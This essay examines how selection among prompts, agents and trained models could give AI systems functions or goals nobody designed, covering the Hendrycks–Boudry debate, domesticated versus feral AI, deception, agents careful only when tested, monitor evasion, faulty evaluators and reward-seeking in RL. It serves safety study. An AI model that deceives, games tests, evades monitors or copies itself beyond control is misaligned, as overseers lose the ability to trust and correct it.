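Millikan's definition has a second part for such cases. An item has a derived function if something with a function of its own produced the item as a means of performing that function. Roloff explains this with Millikan's example of the chameleon. The cells that rearrange pigment in its skin have the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. On one particular branch, this may require a pattern of green and brown that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no history of selection, but it still has the function of hiding the animal from predators, which it derives from the cells that made it. A product inherits only the functions that its producer performs by means of it. Pigment cells might also do some unrelated job, but the pattern would not inherit that function.

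A product can therefore be new and still serve an old purpose. Suppose engineers give an agent a revision step so that it will win more contracts. Any instruction the step writes to that end inherits the function of winning contracts, even if nobody foresaw the instruction. This may describe the self-revising bidders in the study by Ying and others. Their misleading instructions could then have the function of winning contracts even if there was no selection among the instructions. The engineers' general purpose would be part of the reason, even though none of them had asked for deception.

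The maker's role is easier to separate from selection's in the token market. The function a line gets from Claude's rewriting step is to supply variety, and a line demanding more explanation would have supplied it just as well. So if the lines about silence have the function of saving tokens, that function must come from selection.

What a maker intended can also conflict with what selection favoured. This would happen if an engineer wrote a prompt for accurate arithmetic, and a rewritten version that guesses then spread because tokens cost money. The line that tells the model to skip its working would have the selected function of saving tokens. The prompt as a whole would arguably still have the function of producing correct sums, even though it fails to do so, because Millikan lets badly made products keep the functions of their kind as long as they came about in roughly the normal way.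 She needs this rule so that false beliefs still count as beliefs.

Harriet Fagerberg counts conflicts of this kind against Garson's theory. In Garson's usual example, the brain's reward system evolved for pursuing things like food and sex, but learning can give it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson replies that the older theory has the same conflicts, since selection can act at several levels at once. In water striders, for example, sexual aggression may help individual males but harm their group. His reply seems right, and it means that the claim "the prompt is malfunctioning" is incomplete until someone names the function and its source. A conflict is also useful evidence, because if the maker wanted accuracy but market selection preserved guessing, the maker's aim cannot explain the guessing.

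### Theories that do without selection

Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that researchers want to explain. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson treats this causal-role theory as explaining how a system works, whereas selected effects explain why a trait is there. Biologists didn't need to know the evolutionary history of the eyespots on a butterfly's wings to show that they draw predators' attacks away from vital organs. Similarly, an engineer with a badly behaved agent and no record of its ancestors will often get more from Cummins's theory than from Wright's, because Cummins's doesn't require that history.

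The drawback of this theory is that causal roles are easy to find. Millikan points out that clouds arguably have the function of making rain, if we want to explain how soil stays moist. A part must also be able to do something to have the function of doing it, so a heart too diseased to pump doesn't have the function of pumping. The theory gives no single result for the silent calculators, because the line about silence has the role of saving tokens if we are explaining their low costs and of causing errors if we are explaining their low accuracy.

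In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini count only regular contributions to an organism's goals as functions, and they list those goals as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Their account handles new traits better than the selected-effects account does. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, they can say the ability has a function immediately. Requiring regularity excludes flukes, such as a headache that sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office.

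With AI agents, though, whether the system has goals is the question in dispute. If we assumed that an agent in the token market has the goal of staying solvent, the line about silence would have the function of serving that goal, but we could not then cite the function as evidence of the goal. We could instead use people's goals, since Dong and Piccinini also allow tools to have functions. For a customer who wanted correct sums, the line would do harm.

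García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the historical approach. They argue that selection is a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others, and that it does no physical work. A heart must already be pumping and keeping an animal alive before there is anything to select, so function is a cause of selection, not its effect. They also argue that the historical approach leads to a regress, because each heart gets its function from the success of earlier hearts, which got theirs from still earlier ones. In their own account, a function is the work a part does now to keep the organism from running down.

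They are right that selection did not create the trait. The bankruptcy rule was not the source of any prompt's wording, and the first silent prompt saved tokens before any selection had acted on it. But a defender of selected effects can agree with all of this, because the theory is meant to explain why the line is common now, not how the first copy came to work. The regress also ends, since the first copy needed only to save tokens and did not need that as its function. Their other main complaint is that inherited but useless features, such as the heart's red colour, would count as functional. By their own account, this applies only to versions of the theory that leave out "selection for".

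### One line under six theories

The table applies each theory to "You are a silent calculator", on the assumption that selection for low token use did spread the line.

| Theory | Function of the line | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Saving output tokens | Earlier copies saved tokens, and this explains why the line spread |
| Garson's generalised theory | Saving output tokens | The agents also shared a resource, such as the five places for parents |
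| Derived functions | Supplying variety | Claude wrote the line under an instruction to vary the prompt |
| Causal role | Saving tokens or causing errors | Which capacity someone wants to explain |
| Goal contribution | None, unless the agent or a user has a goal that the line serves | Whose goals count |
| Work against decay (García-Valdecasas and Deacon) | None | The line does no work to keep an organism alive |

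The first two rows matter most for an undesigned purpose, because only they trace the function to selection. But they still describe a function, like a heart's, and not a goal. If biting flies learned to land on striped surfaces, a zebra's stripes would not change to keep them off. Likewise, the line about silence would stay the same if the market began paying agents by the word.

Millikan's vocabulary can hide this difference, because she offers her definition of function as a definition of "purpose" too. She believes that, in the actual world, things with complicated goal-directed behaviour always have functions in her sense. But she also says that a thing can have a purpose without any disposition to reach it. In her sense, the line about silence may well have the purpose of saving tokens, even if no agent that carries it would try another way to save them when the usual way stopped working.

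## Deciding how much of the result someone intended

A trait can have a selected-effect function whether or not anyone planned it. Racehorses have long legs because long legs helped earlier racehorses win and breed, and breeders also wanted speed. So before calling a purpose undesigned, we have to judge separately whether it had intenders, meaning people, organisations or AI systems that had the purpose in mind when they set up or steered the selection.

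### Four grades of intention

"Nobody designed it" can mean several things, as these invented cases show.

| What people intended | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone wanted the trait | An engineer wants short answers and keeps the prompts that give them. |
| Someone wanted the criterion but not the trait | A company keeps the support agents with the best customer ratings. The survivors flatter people, which nobody asked for. |
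| Someone set rules with no criterion in mind | To save disk space, an administrator deletes any prompt that nobody has opened for 90 days. Prompts that leave jobs half finished survive because users have to come back to them. |
| Nobody set rules or a criterion | A program copies itself from server to server with small changes, and the copies that the servers' owners fail to notice last longest. |

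Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases in which people choose by a criterion without intending the trait that results. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, points out that he began *On the Origin of Species* with "methodical selection", in which breeders have a result in view, and used unconscious selection as a bridge to natural selection. In one of Darwin's examples, a man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of his own. His criterion is how good the dogs are, and he has no wish to alter the breed, but over the generations owners like him alter it anyway.

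People can also change a species without judging its members. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants return to the wild, distinguishes deliberate selection from the unintended effects of human propagation. Early farmers probably changed wheat unintentionally. Ripe wild wheat drops its grain, so a farmer who cut the stalks and sowed part of the harvest was mostly sowing grain from plants that had kept theirs. The farmer had no criterion for choosing plants, and didn't have to prefer these or even notice them.

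The same selection regime can belong in different rows for different traits. In the token market, Pilgrim and colleagues put a price on tokens and could expect agents to save them, so the purpose of saving tokens was at most partly undesigned. But they didn't ask for "Silence is mandatory". The silent calculators are therefore mainly an example of an undesigned means rather than an undesigned purpose.

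Intentions can also change during selection. Suppose a manager at the company with the flattering agents reads some transcripts in March, sees the flattery and keeps those agents because it works. From then on, she wants the trait. If she sees it and does nothing, she has tolerated it but not selected for it. The useful evidence is therefore a dated record of the criterion the company wrote down before it knew the winners, who read the winners' output, and what those readers did next. If the company built a revision step to keep customers by any means, a flattering instruction from that step may get its function from the company's aim, even if nobody foresaw the instruction.

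### Competition and the people who do the choosing

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that it makes little difference whether people do the selecting. Competing companies and armed forces will copy whichever agents work best, and he expects those agents to deceive, seek power and follow rules loosely. He considers the usual distinction between artificial and natural selection unproductive because competition determines what people select. A company picks the agent that helps it beat its rivals, whatever its managers would prefer. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

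Competition can explain why a manager adopts a criterion, but she still has that criterion in mind. If a rival's low prices force a firm to look for a cheaper agent, someone at the firm wants a cheaper agent, so the agent's low cost is intended. Hendrycks's point is stronger when applied to a whole industry. Each firm may want its agent to ask permission slightly less often than its rivals' agents do. After twenty rounds, no agent asks permission for anything, which none of the firms wanted, although each intended the changes it made.

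He argues that competition favours bad behaviour because agents with looser rules have more options. An agent that obeys the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything open to one that obeys "never break the law", and more, so he expects it to do better in general. Whether it does depends on enforcement. If an illegal shortcut gains 10 units when undetected and loses 200 when detected, it produces an average gain only if the chance of detection is below 1 in 21. Regulators and customers influence both the chance and the penalty, so competition alone doesn't determine which agent does better.

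Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish in a technical sense. Behaviour is selfish if it helps to spread the system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish. But parents who care for their children also spread their own genes, and we don't call parental love selfish in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a model that companies copied because it was honest would be spreading its information through honesty. We therefore can't tell what a system aims at, or whether it is dangerous, just from learning that selection has made it selfish in this technical sense. We need to know which behaviour caused it to be copied.

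### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich reply that a population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and still be a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place populations along several dimensions, such as how accurate copying is and how much success depends on an individual's features rather than luck. They expect AI to be far from the typical biological case because developers borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix, and because designers look ahead when they produce variants and when they choose among them. Boudry and Friederich think foresight in choosing matters most.

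They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. He then predicts selfishness, a trait typical of *blind* selection. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result.

Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral AI by who controls reproduction. AI is domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy, and it becomes feral if it starts copying itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich warn against reading "domesticated" as "safe". An army that selected AI weapons for lethality would still have domesticated AI in this sense.

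Someone can control copying without intending the result. Darwin's pointer keeper, for example, could decide every mating without meaning to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between firms can have outcomes that no firm intended. They argue that such outcomes need not be bad, since aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition must make technology more dangerous. But customers notice airliner crashes, so it is less reassuring about faults they can't see.

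Even for animals, human control is a disputed test of domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. House cats are a familiar problem for this test, because most choose their own mates.

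The dispute continued in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and people gradually lose control. They believe that current trends are pushing AI towards ecosystem scenarios, where they expect cheating, parasitism and deception.

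They also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by their colleagues at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that animal breeders selected traits that did not affect their control over the animals, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them or escape. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. His example refutes the idea that every gain in ability weakens control. But an ordinary chess program can act only on the board, whereas an agent selected for finding security holes could use that skill on the computer that runs it.

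Müller and colleagues add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Doctors don't want that resistance. Similarly, a company that deletes every agent its monitor catches breaking a rule may end up with agents whose violations the monitor misses. The company chose the rule for deleting agents, but it would reject this result if it could see it.

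The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, its many users and competitors act less like breeders than like an ecology. Boudry responds that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often unconsciously, and that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that one type will take over. Having many breeders kept dogs varied because shepherds and hunters wanted different animals. But if a thousand shops each keep whichever chatbot brings customers back most often, they are all selecting by the same criterion, and their chatbots could well converge.

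Boudry grants that platforms may select for engagement and that this can be harmful, but he attributes the harm to human intentions such as making a profit. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. Those companies wanted their product to be addictive, whereas a shop that selects chatbots for repeat business could end up with one that makes lonely people feel guilty for leaving, even though it wanted only the repeat business. The wish for profit explains why the shop was selecting chatbots, but nobody there, including the owner, need have intended to make customers feel guilty.

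Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but will be hard to govern by without measurable thresholds. Two simple measures would be the share of new copies that a person approved and the time it would take someone to stop the copying, though neither would show what anyone intended.

### Does deception need something at stake?

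Boudry condensed his case into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", to the journal that had published the April paper. In *Reply to Boudry* that July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that the AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. As they acknowledged, this copying is not yet a result of evolution, and copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions.

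In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that today's language models don't really deceive anyone, because deception has to serve an interest of the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing patterns understands nothing, but its genes have an interest in a minimal sense, because they become more common if the patterns fool predators. Boudry calls anything that has such an interest a "locus of interest". In his view, a deployed language model has none, because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it misleads people. It therefore only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to feel love.

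Whether there is such a feedback loop depends on which configuration we look at.

| Configuration | Does its own spread depend on what it does? |
|---|---|
| A prompt in the token market | Yes. Prompts that save tokens leave more copies. |
| A note competing for space in an agent's memory | Partly. A useful note stays but may leave no copies. |
| A habit that a model acquires in training | Often. Feedback strengthens or weakens it, and developers may build the next release on the same weights. |
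| A single deployed copy of a model | No, unless its conversations influence later versions. |
| A prompt that someone writes for one job and then deletes | No. |

To support his view, Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. But Boudry's moth dies within weeks, and he assigns the interest to its genes, which are also only parts. If selection acts on a model's parameters, the interest may lie in them rather than in the running system.

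His two essays are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, he says that deception seems to lower a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that deceive. If so, a deceptive habit's chances of lasting do depend on how well it deceives, since a company can retrain a model only for deception that it notices. He could reply that his claim was about models already in use. But a deployed model could still carry a deceptive habit from its training. Similarly, if a moth is the last of its species and has no mate, its genes' future no longer depends on its wings, yet the wings still mislead birds because its ancestors' wings did.

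Boudry explains apparent deception by saying that models learn from human writing and continue whatever story they are given, so a scenario about a rogue AI produces rogue behaviour. The behaviour would then be transmitted from the training text, without any selection for deception. This explanation is a reasonable default when a test uses such a scenario. To find out whether feedback contributed, researchers could compare the model with a version trained on the same text without feedback.

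Even if Boudry were right about deception, having a goal would not require a feedback loop. A chess program with a checkmate test represents a goal, no matter how many copies of it people make. People also pursue goals that don't help them survive or reproduce. Someone who lies to a murderer to protect a stranger, and dies for it, deceives the murderer and has a goal in doing so. A feedback loop also doesn't guarantee a goal. The moth's genes have such a loop, but the moth has no goal of deceiving birds.

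Boudry allows that programmed systems have "goals" in a narrow, context-dependent sense, which he contrasts with the persistent drives and sense of self found in evolved creatures. His argument works best as a warning against assuming that an AI with these narrow goals must also want to preserve itself. It also helps trace where a goal came from. If a configuration's success has never affected how widely it spread, selection among configurations did not give it its goal, and an investigator should look to its programmer, its user or its training text.

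### Traits that a test cannot see

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues also maintain that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to evaluate them "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that for thousands of years dog breeders chose animals by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about genetics.

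Dogs show that people can get traits they want without understanding how those traits arise, but not that selection on outward behaviour keeps unwanted traits out. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Breeders also live with their dogs for years, while developers may test an agent briefly and then use it on a vast scale. An agent that fails disastrously on one task in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 independent test tasks, but would fail about 100 times over a million tasks in use.

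Testing more won't help if the agent behaves differently during tests, because selection can act only on behavior that someone observes. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

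Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular when applied to AI agents that hide selfish motives to get through selection. Such an agent must already be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. That is right for an agent that conceals a motive, but an agent can behave differently in tests without having a motive to do so. Suppose a rewriting step happens to add the line "If the message comes from the quality team, check every figure twice." Prompts with that line would score higher in the quality team's tests and spread, although ordinary customers would get no benefit. The team wanted accurate answers and used its own test results as the criterion, but nobody wanted an agent that was careful only with the testers.

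Two recent models explore how this might happen over many generations. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives each belief in a population of AI models one value for how well it does on an alignment test and another for its real effect. Repeated testing can then spread deceptive beliefs, which do well on the test but not in reality, to the whole population. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), selection favours deception if it gives an AI more descendants than its real usefulness would. Harris suggests that objective criteria for reproduction could reduce the problem, since there would be no judge to win over. They would not keep out every unwanted trait, though, because wrong answers still spread in the token market, where the criterion was completely objective.

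## Asking whether this selection would favour pursuing a goal over fixed habits

Even when selection has shaped a trait that nobody intended, the trait may be only a habit. A prompt that forbids written working saves tokens on every sum, even if nothing in the agent is trying to save them. In many conditions a habit works as well as a goal and takes less computation. The fourth judgement is therefore about the selection regime rather than the behaviour, specifically whether a configuration that pursues an outcome would do better under that regime than one that always does the same thing.

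### When flexibility is worth its cost

A hypothetical market has two kinds of job. A quick job pays 100 units for a short answer and 40 for an answer with full working. A careful job pays 100 for full working and nothing for a short answer. One configuration always answers briefly and another always shows its working. A third reads each job, classifies it as quick or careful, and answers accordingly. The extra reading costs it *c* units per job.

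If 80% of the jobs are quick, the brief habit earns an average of 80 units and the working habit earns 52. A flexible agent that always judges correctly earns 100 − *c*, so it beats both habits if *c* is below 20. If it judges correctly 90% of the time, it earns 93.2 − *c*, so *c* must be below 13.2. If it judges correctly 70% of the time, it earns 79.6 − *c*, which is less than the brief habit earns even when *c* is zero.

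| Share of quick jobs | Earnings of the best habit | Break-even cost if always right | Break-even cost if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | None; flexibility always loses |
| 98% | 98 | 2 | None; flexibility always loses |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 13.2 |
| 62.5% | 62.5 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 70 | 30 | 22 |

Flexibility helps most at 62.5%, where the two habits do equally well. It helps little when nearly all jobs are alike, because a habit then makes few mistakes and a flexible agent that misreads its cues makes more.

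Conditions can also change. If they change slowly, selection can keep up by replacing one habit with another. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how long this takes when an action's chance of success rises permanently from 40% to 60%. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth caused by poor adaptation. If the others also learn, closing a tenth of their gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passing on the improvement, it takes about 22.

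Selection is slow here mainly because the well-adapted type is rare at first. With these numbers, learning is faster in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. Lo and Zhao model a single change, but their figures suggest that if conditions reversed every 50 generations, learners would often catch up but fixed habits seldom would.

None of this requires a goal, because the flexible agent in the job market could follow two rules, "if the job mentions a deadline, answer briefly" and "otherwise, show your working". But more kinds of job require more rules, which use more resources. Suppose each kind of job needs its own rule, each rule uses half a unit of resources per job, and working out the best answer from scratch uses 10 units. The rules would then use less than working out the answer if there were fewer than 20 kinds of job, and more if there were over 20.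 Selection also can't have tested a rule for a situation that no earlier agent met. An agent that works out which answer will earn the most can handle a new kind of job, as long as it knows how the market pays.

Language models change this calculation, because their training has already given them a general ability to reason. An instruction to earn as much as possible takes no more words than an instruction to be silent. An AI agent may therefore need little additional capacity to pursue a goal in conditions where an animal would need a larger brain.

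The token market still gave such a prompt little chance to help, because every round was alike and the agents could not see what they were charged. An agent trying to stay solvent could not have discovered that silence would help, so this market gives no reason to expect that its survivors pursue solvency.

### What the theorems assume

In 2021 John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, proposed a research programme on what he called selection theorems. Each would describe the kind of agent that selection favours in a broad class of environments, for example whether the survivors have consistent preferences or a model of the world.

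In an older argument about exploitation, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps, it has the item it started with and has lost three units. In a market where agents can go bankrupt, selection would remove such agents, and the survivors would act as if they had consistent preferences.

That conclusion holds only if someone keeps offering the swaps, the agent accepts them, and its losses affect its survival. An agent that refuses every trade is as safe as one that chooses consistently. Consistent choices also don't show what is inside the agent, so they justify only an as-if goal (a goal we ascribe because it predicts behaviour well).

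In 2025, Jonathan Richens and co-authors proved that an agent must contain a model of its world if it can reach a wide enough range of goals. The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can observe and reach all of them, and that each action's effects have fixed probabilities. The agent must also be able to pursue many goals that take several steps, with a chance of reaching each that is close to the best possible.

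The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. We give the agent the goal of pressing the button 100 times and getting one of two results, which it must choose with its first move: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. If the agent chooses well, its choice shows whether the probability is above or below roughly 0.6. We can estimate the probability more closely by repeating this with other thresholds. Longer goals and more reliable agents give better estimates.

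The theorem assumes an agent that is already capable, so it doesn't show that a given market or search would produce one. An agent that handles only immediate, one-step goals doesn't need a model of the world. For agents that do need one, the theorem shows that they have the model, but not that they represent a goal, because the goals come from whoever gives the agent its task. Selection for competence at many tasks could therefore produce an excellent model of the world in a system with no lasting aim of its own.

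### Varied training and general strategies

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward, so ways of reasoning inside the model compete roughly as prompts do in a market. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this kind of training does not generally produce systems that try to get reward. For example, rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognising trash, approaching it and putting it away. At the extreme, a model could memorise a good action for every situation it meets in training.

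Varied training makes memorising less effective. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

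The amount of computation matters because training episodes have to be divided among environments. With 1,000 episodes in one environment, a habit suited to that environment can improve in every episode. If those episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit suited to just one of them can improve in only ten. A strategy that transfers perfectly between environments can still improve in all 1,000. A strategy that transfers poorly loses most of this advantage.

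*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, presents a toy model of this idea. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about getting reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Reward-seeking can take over because it gets more reward at the start or because it improves faster. When lessons carry over between environments, adding environments strengthens these effects, so even a tendency that is very rare before training can dominate if the training is varied enough. In the simplest cases, rarer tendencies need more environments, and the relationship is roughly linear on logarithmic scales.

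The result depends on the assumptions about transfer. In the essay's more realistic simulations, selection favours reward-seeking only if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help attempts that involve reasoning about reward. The essay calls this assumption probably unrealistic, but adds that dropping it in one plausible way would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

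A more important objection, from one reader, is that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. So showing that varied training favours general strategies doesn't show that it favours a goal, let alone reward-seeking. Another reader suggested that thinking about reward may be extra work on top of the skill each task needs anyway. Whether the benefit outweighs that extra work is the same break-even question as in the job market.

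Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is only one of a family of motivations that would do very well in training, and that it has no special status among them. The paper also argues that any of these motivations is far from certain to arise, partly because developers may be able to make the motivations they want do almost as well. A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning also matter, so two systems could go through the same selection regime and end up with different strategies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how these tendencies affect the result, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

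A goal could spread without contributing to success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that undergo selection during training even though the reward doesn't target them, both in what a model writes and in its internal activity. If reasoning about reward merely accompanied careful checking, and the checking earned the reward, varied training could spread both.

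### When the survivors are not maximisers

A selection regime can also favour individuals that do not maximise their own expected success. In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses action *a* or action *b*, and the state of their shared environment determines which action works. Action *a* works with probability *p*. Individuals that chose the working action leave *m* offspring each, and the others leave none.

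Members of a lineage inherit the same probability *f* of choosing *a*. In a large lineage, a share *f* of the members chooses it, so the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* when *a* works and *m*(1 − *f*) when *b* works. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run result depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *f* is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* = *p*. The most successful lineage therefore chooses each action as often as that action works.

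If *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 2, an individual that always chooses *a* has 1.4 offspring on average, while one that chooses it 70% of the time has 1.16. But a lineage that always chooses *a* dies out the first time *b* works, so its chance of lasting 20 generations is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. Its average is high because of the rare runs in which *a* works every time and the population doubles each generation.

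A lineage with *f* = 0.9 survives bad generations but loses too much in them. Lo and Zhao show that its shortfall in log growth, compared with the best lineage, is

0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.15

in nats, the units of natural logarithms. This means that it falls behind by about 14% per generation. With two offspring per success, the lineage at *f* = 0.7 grows by about 9% per generation in the long run and the one at *f* = 0.9 shrinks by about 7%.

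The result depends on the shared environment. If *a* worked or failed separately for each individual, a large lineage would grow by almost the same factor, *m*[*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)], in every generation. With *p* above one half, that factor is greatest when everyone chooses *a*. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the copies succeed and fail together. Copies of a trading prompt that bet on the same currency do, but support agents with separate customers mostly don't.

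In the shared environment, selection favours something like choosing between actions at random, with fixed weights. Each individual commits entirely to one action, so it cannot hedge, though an observer who followed it might think it was hedging. The lineage as a whole behaves as if it were maximising growth, so if anything here has an as-if goal, it is the lineage.

Adding a reliable cue to the model can make flexibility advantageous again. If individuals could tell in advance which action would work, all of them would leave *m* offspring. The best coin-tossing lineage falls short of that by 0.61 nats when *p* = 0.7, so flexible individuals would win as long as using the cue reduced their offspring by less than about 46%. With separate risks, the best habit already leaves 0.7*m* offspring, so the reduction would have to be less than 30%. Shared risk can thus favour a habit that looks irrational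 while also increasing the benefit of replacing it with one that responds to cues.

### More search with a wrong evaluator

Lo and Zhao also model agents that direct their own improvement. In each generation, an agent creates *n* variants of its behaviour. An evaluator keeps the best one, which the agent then improves by learning. More variants always speed up adaptation, though each extra one helps less. In the example where the action's chance of success rose from 40% to 60%, reducing the lost growth to 1% of its initial value took 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

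Those figures assume a correct evaluator. Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluator instead measures closeness to a wrong target, the agent approaches that target, and gets there sooner with more variants. Its measured performance improves as fast as it would with a correct evaluator.

Suppose the best behaviour in that example is still *f* = 0.6, but the evaluator's target is 0.8. The agent starts at 0.4, where it loses 0.081 nats of growth per generation. Its real performance improves until *f* reaches 0.6 and then gets worse. At 0.8 it loses 0.105 nats, more than at the start, even though its measured score has risen the whole time. At the model's long-run rates, it comes within 0.01 of the wrong target in about nine generations with one variant and about five with ten variants.

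Selection on actual outcomes can still correct the population if some lineage already behaves correctly. If that lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, it takes roughly 90 generations to become common. Smaller errors take longer to correct. If the evaluator's target were 0.65, the wrong behaviour would reduce a lineage's log growth by only about 0.005 nats per generation, and the correction would take roughly 1,700 generations.

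The agent doesn't have to represent 0.8 internally for this to happen, because the standard is in the evaluator. But the agent's successive versions approach 0.8 from any starting point in the model, so the process of revision is goal-directed in the minimal sense. Someone who looked only at that process could easily mistake an error in the agent's test for an aim of the agent. The theorem also assumes that search and learning always move towards the evaluator's target, but real agents may get stuck or change in unrelated ways.

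### The level and time span of selection

Two selection processes can act on the same system over different periods and favour different behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with small machine-learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their example of the danger was a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by improving its predictions or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict.

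In their first test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so predicting zero for each gave the lowest expected error on that step. But whenever the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number became exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. It therefore lowers the total error over time if that variance is greater than 0.25.

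Krueger and colleagues first trained the basic learner by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its predictions to reduce the current error. The learner behaved as intended, because making the next step easier does not reduce the current error. They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, the loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned, and randomly alters settings such as the speed of learning. It ranks the learners by their error on the last step of the interval, so a learner that predicted more than 0.5 on the step before has an advantage.

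With the outer loop, the learners often failed the test by making the predictions that helped later. The researchers had added selection over a longer period without changing the measure of error. In a second test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, in which defecting gave more reward immediately and cooperating gave more later. The researchers set the agent to count only immediate reward, so they expected it to defect. Population-based training could again favour later reward, leading the agent to cooperate, and Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, sometimes did too.

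The first test also clearly shows that selection can favour long-term benefit without producing foresight. The learner had no inputs and consisted of little more than two adjustable numbers. If one of them settles at 0.6, it helps later success on every step, but nothing in the learner represents the future. Selection over the longer time span happened in the outer loop, and the surviving learner still had only a fixed habit.

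The shop that keeps the chatbots with the most returning customers has the same structure. Training on ratings of single replies does not reward a chatbot for making a customer feel guilty about leaving. But if the shop compares chatbots after a month and copies the winner, making customers feel guilty can help a chatbot get copied. An investigator who examined only the training would miss the reason for the behaviour. The investigator also needs to find out what gets copied at each level, how long it runs before anyone compares it with its rivals, and whether the later benefits of an action go to the copy that took it.

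Krueger and colleagues tried to break that last connection with "context swapping", in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. With ten copies and selection every five steps, a round of selection always happens before a learner returns to an environment it has changed. This prevented the problem in the small tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

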